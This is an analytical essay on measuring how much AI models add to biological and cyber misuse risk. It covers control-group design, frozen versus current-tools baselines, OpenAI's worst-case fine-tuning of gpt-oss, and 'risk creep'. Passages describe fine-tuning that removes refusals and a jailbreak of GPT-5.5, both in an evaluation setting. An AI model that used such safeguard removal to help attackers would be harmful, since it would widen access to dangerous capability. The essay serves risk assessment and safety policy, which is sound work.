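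On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who chose correctly (21%) completed the practical stage. On the new count, it was 12 of 29 (41%). Rodriguez and colleagues say the true rate "could be as high as" 41%, because some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical work anyway. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest. The 41% does not measure uplift, since it describes only people who had AI.

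The finding helps explain why the control group kept up. According to Hong and colleagues, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials in this task. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. The control group did better at only one of the 22 steps, which was completing this task.

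Definitions of uplift usually treat a model as an addition to the baseline, but people with a model use the baseline resources less. In the laboratory trial they made fewer internet searches, and in OpenAI's trial they opened fewer web pages. If a model's confident wrong answer replaces a search that would have found the right one, access to the model can make a person less likely to succeed.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift. This seems likely, but the inference is based on the newer models' advice, which a novice would still have to carry out. Few of the people who had chosen correctly went on to succeed, so many novices could still fail at that stage.

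If the models of mid-2025 added little in the laboratory, a control group allowed to use them would have performed about as well as one that was not. The measured uplift of a 2026 model on laboratory tasks would then be about the same whether the baseline was frozen or included those older models. On the computer-based questions, where the older models already helped a great deal, the choice of baseline would make a large difference.

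### Keeping AI out of the control group

A no-AI baseline is only as good as the control group's abstinence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unauthorised use of models by control participants, known as contamination, among the threats to a valid comparison. Its effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a share c of the control group secretly uses the model and then succeeds as often as the people who are supposed to have it. If b is the success rate without the model and s the rate with it, then

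measured difference = (1 − c) × (s − b)

In the watch example, if a quarter of a control group with the tools of 2021 secretly used the new model, the group's success rate would rise from 4% to 6%. The measured difference would fall from eight percentage points to six, and the ratio from 3 to 2. Cheating makes the model look less useful, so a developer that wants to release the model has no commercial reason to prevent cheating.

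Participants can also break the rule without meaning to, by reading the AI-written answer on a search page. The trials dealt with this in different ways:

- OpenAI told the control group that any use of generative AI would lead to disqualification, and named the AI features of search engines explicitly. A supervisor watched the biologists' screens in person, and staff took away their phones.
- Zhang and colleagues had participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI answer. Their platform recorded every use of a model, but they could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most of those answering the written questions worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, and so had little reason to cheat.
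- Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops and phones and blocked all known AI tools, including AI answers in search results, on both the devices and the network. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home.

The technical blocks used by Hong and colleagues are the most convincing of these measures, because they do not depend on participants noticing which part of a page an AI wrote. Still, four of the 76 people in the control group said in a survey that they had occasionally used AI to help them study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. By the formula above, even if all four had benefited fully, their AI use would have hidden only about 5% of any difference. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The true number of AI users could be higher, because the survey relied on people admitting that they broke the rules.

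Answers can also leak through the ordinary web. Zhang and colleagues found that a few participants had seen questions from two of the public sets posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one set and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other. Such leaks can help both groups, so their effect on the measured uplift is harder to predict.

Strict rules can also make the control group less capable than real people without AI. Hong and colleagues let participants read forums but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging. This makes sense if the researchers want to know what someone can do alone. But a real novice could disguise a question as schoolwork and might get a useful reply from a stranger. Some of the uplift measured under these rules could come from the model giving help that a stranger would otherwise have given.

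People's habits are changing as well. In OpenAI's trial, around half of the students already used language models every day. Someone who normally asks a chatbot may be out of practice at searching and comparing sources, and could do worse without AI than a similar person in 2021. That would make the uplift over 2021 look larger than it is, while anything participants had already learned from chatbots would make it look smaller. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews in which 16 people who had run such trials described "shifting user baselines" and settings where it is hard to keep AI out.

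### A trial with three groups

A trial with three groups could measure uplift against both kinds of baseline at once. The first group would have the internet but no AI, the second would have the internet and existing models, and the third would also have the new model. In the watch example, the groups' success rates would be 4%, 10% and 12%, so the new model's uplift would be eight points over the internet alone and two points over the internet with existing models.

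The last group, which gets the new model, should also keep the older ones, because a real attacker would still have them. The middle group should have open-weight models and the public, safeguarded versions of commercial models. The researchers would also have to decide whether to switch off the new model's safeguards to measure what it can do, or leave them on to measure what its release would add. A trial that removed safeguards from only the new model would mix the effect of better abilities with the effect of fewer refusals.

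This design could also make the comparison between old and new models blind. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no placebo for a language model, since people know whether they have one, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. The comparison with the no-AI group therefore could not be blind. But if both groups with AI used the same interface, they would not have to know which models they were using.

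The main obstacle is sample size. The laboratory trial had 153 participants in total, but telling 12% from 10% would take about 6,400 people in each of the two groups with AI, by the earlier calculation. A developer might settle for showing that the new model adds less than five percentage points, the trigger in the watch example. If the true difference is two points, a trial would still need about 2,350 people per group to have a 95% chance of showing this at a 5% significance level.

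Researchers could reduce these numbers by scoring progress instead of only success or failure, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. They could also compare each person's work with and without the model. In the Amazon trial, one group made a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues call the improvement "revisionist uplift", as opposed to the "generative uplift" of people who start with the model. But nobody in that trial revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from a second day's work. Having the control-only group return for a second day would have solved this.

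The Amazon trial had three groups, but none used existing AI models as a baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three different conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the human contributes anything, but not how much a new model adds beyond older ones.

None of the five trials in the table compared a new model with models that were already public. Anthropic may have come closest with a 2026 trial that compared PhD-level biologists with and without access to various models, described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with AI scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. But a trial with 33 participants could detect only a very large difference between models. A full version of the design would also need to give the middle group other companies' models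 and open-weight models, because an attacker is not limited to one developer's earlier products.

The laboratory trial nearly made such a comparison by accident. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and participants in the AI group could use it immediately. But they could also switch freely between old and new models and had already spent six weeks learning, so nobody can tell how much GPT-5 added.

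## Comparing a new model with models already released

A developer that wants to know how much its new model adds to those already public can test the models directly, without human participants. It gives the new model and the public ones the same questions and tasks, then compares the scores. This costs much less than a trial with people, and because a model can attempt each problem many times, the developer doesn't need the huge groups that a three-way trial would. But a score is only indirect evidence of uplift. If a new model scores five points higher than an old one on questions about failed experiments, nobody knows how many more novices would succeed with it.

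Attackers can use a different model for each task, so the comparison on each test should be with the best rival they can get:

gain on a task = new model's score − highest score among available rivals

If the result is negative, the gain is zero, because nobody has to use the new model. A developer that compares its model with a single rival, or with the average of several, may overstate what the new model adds.

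### The case for counting what attackers already have

The strongest argument for a current-tools baseline is that withholding a model cannot take away an ability attackers already have. In the watch example, withholding the new model prevents only the last two points' worth of repairs, and it also denies the model to everyone with a legitimate use for it.

To be consistent, a developer has to apply the same reasoning to the benefits. If the developer withholds the new model, researchers and start-ups can still use the older one, so they lose only the improvement. The argument for release is therefore most convincing when the new model is much better or cheaper for ordinary work but hardly better for attacks. It also assumes that the rival model stays available.

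A case from 2026 shows how the argument can go wrong. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave only a small group access. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, and AISI found the two models about equally good at cyberattacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, commented that Anthropic could perhaps have skipped the extra caution. But attackers did not yet have access to GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made its decision, so the comparison could at most have justified wider access later. Even then, GPT-5.5 had safeguards that OpenAI could improve, and OpenAI updated them after AISI developed a jailbreak in six hours.

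### How OpenAI assessed gpt-oss

OpenAI made a much more careful comparison before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers had often tested how reliably an open-weight model refused dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tried to find the most help an attacker could get from the larger gpt-oss model.

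OpenAI trained private versions of gpt-oss to comply with every request and to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It had in mind an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports on whether the tuned model reached the High threshold, which for biology uses the 2021 baseline. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that it did not, in either biology or cybersecurity. The card also makes a current-tools comparison, considering whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI concluded that it would not.

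Wallace and colleagues say they gave the comparison with existing technology more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after release. This is a good reason to treat rivals' open models as permanent, but gpt-oss would be permanent too, which seems a reason to give more weight to absolute risk.

The biology tests covered four kinds of knowledge:

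- *Tacit knowledge*: multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn from colleagues or in the laboratory.
- *Long answers*: written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- *Published protocols*: finding a deliberate error in a published laboratory procedure.
- *Unpublished protocols*: the same kind of task with procedures that are not online.

The scores below are percentages. The three open models from other companies are DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI tested its closed model o3 with refusals removed, to approximate what an attacker could get by evading the model's safeguards.

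| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long answers | Published protocols | Unpublished protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, no browsing | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss, fully tuned, with browsing | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
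| Human experts (80th percentile; rough estimate for long answers) | 63 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |
| *Tuned gpt-oss minus best open rival* | *+1.1* | *−5.3* | *+4.4* | *+7.3* |

The tuned model led the open rivals on three of the four tests, but two of those leads were small. The lead on published protocols amounts to about five of the test's 108 questions. Only the lead on unpublished protocols was clearly larger than chance. (Wallace and colleagues also write that the tuned model beat o3 by a point on tacit knowledge, whereas the model card has o3 in front. Nothing depends on this.)

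SecureBio ran four further tests. On average the tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level "capture the flag" problems, in which a model has to break into a small system to find hidden text. The extra training had made little difference because the original model had not been refusing these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

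OpenAI compared gpt-oss's cyber results only with o3's, not with those of any other open model. The results are evidence about whether gpt-oss reached the High threshold, but they cannot show whether it let attackers do more than they already could with open models.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. They said these results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the later conference version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) wrote that they believed the "net new harm" was limited.

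### How much depends on o3

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. If the tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High too. This inference depends on the original judgement about o3, which was a close call.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release of gpt-oss. It notes that o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert score on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using. The exception was the test with published protocols, so OpenAI's assessment depended heavily on that test. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent as High less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss.

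METR asked for clear criteria for the High rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them. Without the thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how far the tuned gpt-oss fell short of High. OpenAI was still right to set them in advance.

The review was otherwise fairly productive. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR considered five of its six most urgent ones fully implemented. But OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

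### Rivals without the same tuning

OpenAI did not tune the three open rivals or give them a web browser, although it did use jailbreaks to get past their refusals on the long-answer test. It therefore compared a tuned gpt-oss with rivals more or less as they were released. It would be more useful to compare the best an attacker could get from gpt-oss with the best they could get from a rival.

This makes gpt-oss appear to add more than it did. Tuning cannot leave an attacker worse off, because they can always go back to the original version, so each rival's worst case is at least as bad as its score in the table. Wallace and colleagues make the same point. The bias works against their conclusion, which makes the conclusion more credible.

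The first row of the table roughly shows the size of the bias. With its refusals removed but no browsing or extra biology training, gpt-oss trailed the best open rival by about eight points on tacit knowledge, 14 on long answers and one on published protocols, but led by five on unpublished protocols. If browsing and extra training had helped the rivals as much as they helped gpt-oss, the fully tuned models would show the same gaps, and gpt-oss would lead on only one of the four tests.

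OpenAI may also have erred in the other direction, by underestimating what gpt-oss could do. Its training sets were small, its supporting software was simple, and an attacker could try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. OpenAI used its strongest training methods, so this is probably the smaller error for most attackers. But METR points out that OpenAI's scenario left out better-resourced organisations, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

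The missing tuning matters differently to someone who cares about absolute risk. If the rivals' scores are too low, attackers could already do more in August 2025 than the table suggests. The release of gpt-oss then looks less significant, but the overall risk looks higher.

The one clear lead, seven points on the test with unpublished protocols, also deserves more attention than the average. That test comes closest to the trouble novices have in a laboratory when something has gone wrong and no web page explains it. The lead might matter more than a tie on tacit knowledge, or it might not matter at all to someone who can't carry out the correction. The framework has no rule for converting a lead on one test into a "meaningful" amount of help.

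### A moving target

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's test is "based on a moving target", tied to internal frameworks and made without external oversight. The criticism about oversight is a little unfair, since OpenAI consulted three outside reviewers, though none could block the release. The criticism about a moving target is right, and the assessment itself provides the evidence.

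OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the evaluation. On tacit knowledge, the tuned gpt-oss was seven points ahead of DeepSeek but only one point ahead of Kimi K2. DeepSeek remained the best open rival on the two protocol tests, so adding the newer models didn't change those comparisons. OpenAI still cites the progress of Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 as the reason gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a month or so earlier, it would have had a weaker case for releasing the same model.

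On a strict current-tools view, it was right to include the two new models in the baseline, since they were available and leaving them out would have made it out of date. But the method doesn't limit how far the baseline can rise. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too, in case a series of open releases reaches the High level in small steps.

Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag problems between August and November 2025. OpenAI's finding that the best models were well below High in cybersecurity was reasonable when published, but a developer could not have relied on it for long.

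### Who else makes the comparison

Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, complains that Meta and DeepSeek do not visibly ask what malicious tuning could do to their models. These rivals' untested releases become part of the more careful developer's baseline and make its own model easier to justify.

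For some open-weight models of 2026, outside testers have made the comparison instead. AISI published its comparisons of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models after the developers had released the weights. Governments and other developers can learn from such a comparison what attackers now have, but it comes too late to inform the release decision. Moonshot cut material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but this does not replace a comparison because it does not measure which abilities the model still has.

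The baseline is hard to predict even a few months ahead. AISI studied the lag between open and closed models, but warned that its result could not show whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A developer therefore had no firm basis for planning its safeguards around a steady gap.

Testers of closed models often reuse the same tests from one release to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four knowledge tests, this OpenAI model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested. On questions that only a handful of specialists can answer, it scored 68%, about nine points above an earlier OpenAI model. It also outscored every human expert on all four tests, as earlier OpenAI models had. By keeping the tests the same, testers can measure both the latest improvement and the total improvement across releases.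 The total will stop being informative if models start to get nearly everything right.

### Cyber harm in dollars

Test scores have no natural unit of harm, and one way around this is to estimate the damage in money. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do so for cyberattacks. They divide cybercrime into ten types, from phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure, and calculate for each:

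added harm = extra attempts due to AI × P(success) × harm per success

One estimate of the harm AI could add through ransomware attacks on large companies starts with 50,000 attempts a year without AI. It assumes that AI increases attempts by 10%, that 60% of the extra attempts succeed, and that each success causes $4 million of harm. That gives 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The formula leaves out any improvement in attacks that would have happened anyway.

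For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, available to the public through a paid API, the added harm from the ten types totals $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then vary how the developer releases the model and how much harm cybercrime would cause each year without AI. They call that harm without AI the baseline, so here the word means an amount of damage, not a set of tools. The table gives the added harm in billions of dollars a year.

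| Release | If cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public API | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| API with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| API for vetted users | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The $500 billion is another research team's central estimate of the cost of cybercrime, including spending on defence as well as losses. The outer columns use the ends of its 90% confidence interval. The figures in each row are proportional to the cost at the top of the column, because the model always adds the same fraction for AI, about 14% for a public API. The columns therefore show how the results change with the cost of cybercrime, but not whether 14% is right. Even with the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which is surely too low,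 the same fraction would give about $2.3 billion.

Anterola and colleagues compare these amounts with $1 billion, a threshold taken from California's definition of catastrophic risk. Within each row, the amounts are either all above or all below $1 billion, so the conclusion does not depend on the assumed cost of cybercrime. It depends much more on how the model is released. Moving from a public API to vetted users cuts the estimated harm by a factor of about 200, but that factor comes from the researchers' guesses about how well vetting works, and the doubling for open weights is also a guess. They acknowledge this and call the figures audit targets. The $1 billion is also a loose benchmark, because California's figure is for a single incident and theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

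These columns all hold constant what attackers already have. Anterola and colleagues also give totals for less capable models, and subtracting those from the total for a Mythos-level model shows what it would add to each set of tools. The success rate for attacks on large companies comes from AISI's 32-step cyber range, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. An earlier AISI report gave three of ten for Mythos Preview, so the last column repeats the calculation with that figure. All amounts assume a public API and $500 billion of cybercrime.

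| What attackers already have | Added by Mythos Preview, at 6 of 10 | At 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $67.9 billion | $58.9 billion |
| Models that never complete the range | $18.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| GPT-5.5 | $12.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

About $50 billion of the first figure comes from phishing and other mostly low-skill crime, where the calculation gives older models as much effect as Mythos Preview, so a current-tools baseline removes all of it. The rest is based on very little evidence. With ten attempts each, a gap as large as six successes against two would appear about 17% of the time even if the two models were equally good. Using the earlier result lowers the total by 13% but the gain over GPT-5.5 by 75%. As in trials with people, the small gain over current tools is the hardest to measure.

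The individual dollar figures deserve little trust in any case. AISI's range has no active defenders, so a 60% completion rate there is a poor guide to success against a real company. A second method in the same paper, which multiplies the chances of success at each step, gives 8.4%. That would reduce the estimated harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The estimates also assume that AI doesn't help defenders.

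Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the 32-step range with a fixed amount of computing. Their proposed threshold does not use the dollar estimates. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both cross it, and so would any later model that completed the range, however many other models had already done so. No model from before 2026 had completed the range, so the rule in effect uses the models of 2025 as a fixed baseline.

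## How small increases add up when the baseline moves

If a developer compares each new model only with the best one already available, total risk can keep growing without any model crossing the threshold. This is *risk creep*, and it can happen even when every assessment is honest and correct.

Let s₀ be the success rate at the start and sᵢ the rate after release number i. The gain from that release is

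dᵢ = sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁

Adding up the gains from n releases cancels all the rates in between:

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ = sₙ − s₀

With a current-tools baseline, the developer checks each release's gain separately against the trigger, d. After n releases, the total rise can come close to n × d without reaching the trigger, so the limit on the total rise grows with every release. With a frozen baseline, the developer checks the total rise against d.

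In the watch example, beginners reached 10% with the best available model and 12% with the new one. Suppose these were the third and fourth models in a series of five, each of which added two percentage points.

| Release | Success rate | Gain over previous model | Gain over tools of 2021 | Trigger, current-tools baseline | Trigger, frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | – | – | – |
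| 1 | 6% | 2 points | 2 points | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| 2 | 8% | 2 points | 4 points | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| 3 | 10% | 2 points | 6 points | Does not fire | Fires |
| 4 | 12% | 2 points | 8 points | Does not fire | Fires |
| 5 | 14% | 2 points | 10 points | Does not fire | Fires |

With the current-tools baseline, the five-point trigger never fires, even though the success rate has risen by ten points. Out of a thousand beginners, 140 now repair their watches, up from 40. With the frozen baseline, the trigger fires at the third release. If the safeguards on that model and its successors worked perfectly, and nobody else released anything comparable, the success rate would stay at 8%.

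A model that stays below the trigger is released without extra safeguards, so everyone can use its full ability, and the baseline for the next model rises by the full two points, more than it would if the model were well guarded.

A single release that took beginners from 4% to 14% would set off the trigger under either baseline. Whether a release sets it off under the current-tools rule therefore depends on the size of the step, and developers that release more often take smaller steps. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April.

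Studies are also most likely to miss small increases. A study would need about 7,300 people per group to distinguish 14% from 12%, but only about 200 to distinguish 14% from 4%.

A trigger based on ratios has the same problem, except that the gains multiply. The five releases raise the success rate by factors of 1.5, 1.33, 1.25, 1.2 and 1.17. No single release doubles the rate, but together they multiply it by 3.5. The same two-point gain also produces a smaller ratio each time, because the starting rate is higher.

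*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Growth is exponential if each release multiplies the risk by a similar factor. For example, five releases that each multiply the risk by 1.5 would raise it 7.6 times overall. If each release adds a similar amount instead, the growth is linear. The paper accepts that comparing a new model with other models can be a useful way to measure what it adds, but it objects to letting an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous one, which it calls a "slippery slope".

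Concern about risk creep so far rests more on arithmetic than on observation. AISI found that open-weight models have become more capable while staying about as far behind closed ones. This fits the pattern but does not show that anyone used the small gap to justify a release. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss is closer to an example, because the company cited the progress of other open models and its researchers warned that a series of such releases could reach the High level in small steps.

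### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* addresses this problem most directly. It contrasts a *pre-AI* baseline, which leaves out modern AI systems, with a *post-AI* baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model's added risk look acceptable while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

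The terms "pre-AI" and "post-AI" don't quite match "frozen" and "current-tools". A control group with today's websites and no AI has a pre-AI baseline that isn't frozen. Risk creep depends on whether new AI models enter the baseline, which happens only if the baseline is post-AI.

The inconsistency that Alaga and Chen found in developers' frameworks matters more after several model releases. Before the first release in the watch series, both baselines produce the same result. By the fifth, a developer that has not committed to either baseline can truthfully report a gain of two points or ten.

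Alaga and Chen make three recommendations:

- Developers should say whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline.
- They should be more transparent about the factors that affect risk.
- They should prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

A developer could follow the first by adding one sentence to its framework. This would not prevent risk creep, but readers would know which figure they were looking at. The third is much harder because somebody has to measure aggregate risk and decide what level is unacceptable, and no single developer can do either with much authority.

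The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, shares the worry. In June 2025 it used the term "risk creep" for small increases that stay below individual "net new" thresholds but compound into significant growth. It left the choice of baseline open. One approach it mentioned was for developers to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and to share enough information to make this possible. That would stop participating companies from undercutting one another, but it would not stop risk creep, because models could become more capable while standards stayed the same, and a company outside the agreement could still lower the baseline.

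### One careless release

A post-AI baseline depends on the most dangerous model available, so a single developer can move it. Suppose beginners are at 8%, and a careful developer has a model that would take them to 14%. The gain is six points, so the developer prepares safeguards. Before it finishes, a careless rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The careful developer's gain is now zero, and its next model could take beginners to almost 19% without setting off the trigger.

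Williams and colleagues describe this as letting the least responsible company set the baseline for the industry. They distinguish it from the "boiling frog" pattern, in which nobody does anything conspicuously reckless and the small increases go unnoticed. A sudden, reckless release is easy to see, so people could respond with public criticism or regulation, but no single step in the gradual pattern would give them an obvious occasion to do so.

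The baseline can stay higher even after the model that raised it is withdrawn. If the careless rival offered its model as an online service, it might withdraw the model after two months. By then, other developers may have released comparable models because the first one was available, in which case attackers would lose nothing from the withdrawal.

A baseline can also rise between releases. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. But it notes that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm the model could do later, because people can retrain it in ways that weaken its safeguards. If users improved the 10% model until it took beginners to 13%, the extra three points would enter the baseline without any developer comparing them with a threshold.

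### When each developer cites the others

When there are several developers, a counterfactual test can fail to identify any of their models as a cause of an increase. Suppose beginners succeed 10% of the time without help, and companies A and B each sell a model that raises this to 16%. If only one company withdrew its model, beginners would still have the other, so the rate would stay at 16%. Each company can correctly say that its model adds nothing, yet the rate would fall to 10% if both withdrew.

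Dividing the six points equally between the companies would not help, because three points each is still below the trigger. An assessor has to consider the two models together and ask what would happen if both companies acted.

If A had released its model first, it would have had to count all six points. But a company's baseline can also include models it expects its rivals to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Two companies could each release a model because they expected the other to, even though neither would have done so if it had expected the other to hold back.

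Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill even without exposure at that mine. Some legal systems would still hold every mine liable, dropping the usual requirement that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

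The analogy is inexact, since a mine has a duty to its own workers and an AI developer has no such relationship with the victims of an attack. But it shows that "it would have happened anyway" need not settle who is responsible. Meta's test for its highest risk level relies on that argument, because it requires a catastrophe that "would not occur without this particular model".

### The case against holding one developer to the total

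Some developers object that they cannot control the total risk, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. The previous version committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

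The argument is strongest for a company whose rivals are close behind and weaker for one in the lead. If only one developer can take beginners from 12% to 14%, that developer decides whether the increase happens, at least until someone catches up. Anthropic partly accepts this distinction. If it had clear evidence that it alone had reached its threshold for automated AI research, it would delay development as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead.

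Another reply is that existing risk calls for public defences, and that withholding one more model does little to reduce it. In the watch series, withholding the fifth model keeps the success rate at 12% instead of 14%. If parts suppliers turned amateurs away and this halved the success rate, it would fall to 7% even with the fifth model available. That is a good argument for spending more on defences such as screening orders for synthetic genetic material. But governments can judge how much to spend only if they know the total risk, and defences may take years to build while new models appear every few months. Doing both would bring the rate down to 6%.

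The last complaint is that a frozen baseline is unfair. If beginners can already reach 14%, a newcomer whose model takes them to 10% must still add safeguards, although the model gives them nothing new. Commenters on *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) quote an earlier warning that commitments could be "too hard to enforce across the board", leaving responsible companies to bear them alone.

The newcomer would have to add safeguards, which is a real burden, but it would not necessarily have to abandon the model. The burden is unfair only in comparison with rivals that ignore the rule. If every developer with a model above 9% had to meet the same standard, the newcomer would be treated like everyone else. The complaint is therefore a better argument for a common rule than for a moving baseline.

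### Reporting against both baselines

The easiest remedy is to publish two figures, such as "two points over the best available model, ten points over the tools of 2021". Readers could then see both the increase from this release and the total increase since 2021.

The second figure requires an estimate of the risk without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds one from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for scenarios such as phishing and ransomware against small companies. The cyber study then calculates how much risk is added if every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. This method doesn't need a control group that is kept away from chatbots. But many real attackers make little use of AI, so the result is closer to an upper limit than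 to the current total.

A developer could instead add up the gains it measured at each release. This takes little effort, but the errors accumulate. If each of five independent measurements has a standard error of one percentage point, the total has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The developer could check the running total with an occasional direct comparison against the original baseline.

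Anthropic already reports something similar. In a review of its August 2026 *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz approves that it covers both the absolute risk from the company's models and the marginal risk given everyone else's. The policy behind the report adds requirements if Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The company must then explain how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company.

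These rules make gradual increases in risk harder to hide, but they do not set a point at which the increases must stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the London research non-profit GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it will not keep. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

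### A cap on the cumulative increase

A cap would set that stopping point. For a single developer, capping the sum of its gains at five points is almost the same as freezing the baseline and using a five-point trigger, because the gains add up to sₙ − s₀.

The difference appears when several developers release models in turn. If five companies had each released one model in the watch series, each would have used two of its own five points. None would have reached its cap, but beginners would still be at 14%. A cap for each company is fairer than a frozen baseline because it doesn't count rivals' releases against a company, but it does not limit the total increase.

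A cap for the whole industry would limit the total, but somebody would have to divide it among the companies. Allocating it first come, first served would reward companies for rushing. Equal shares would give as much to a company that never trains a dangerous model as to one that does. The industry would also need a common way of measuring gains, a shared record of them, and an authority that could act against a company that exceeded its share. An annual allowance would be easier to negotiate, but five points a year would still allow an increase of 50 points over a decade.

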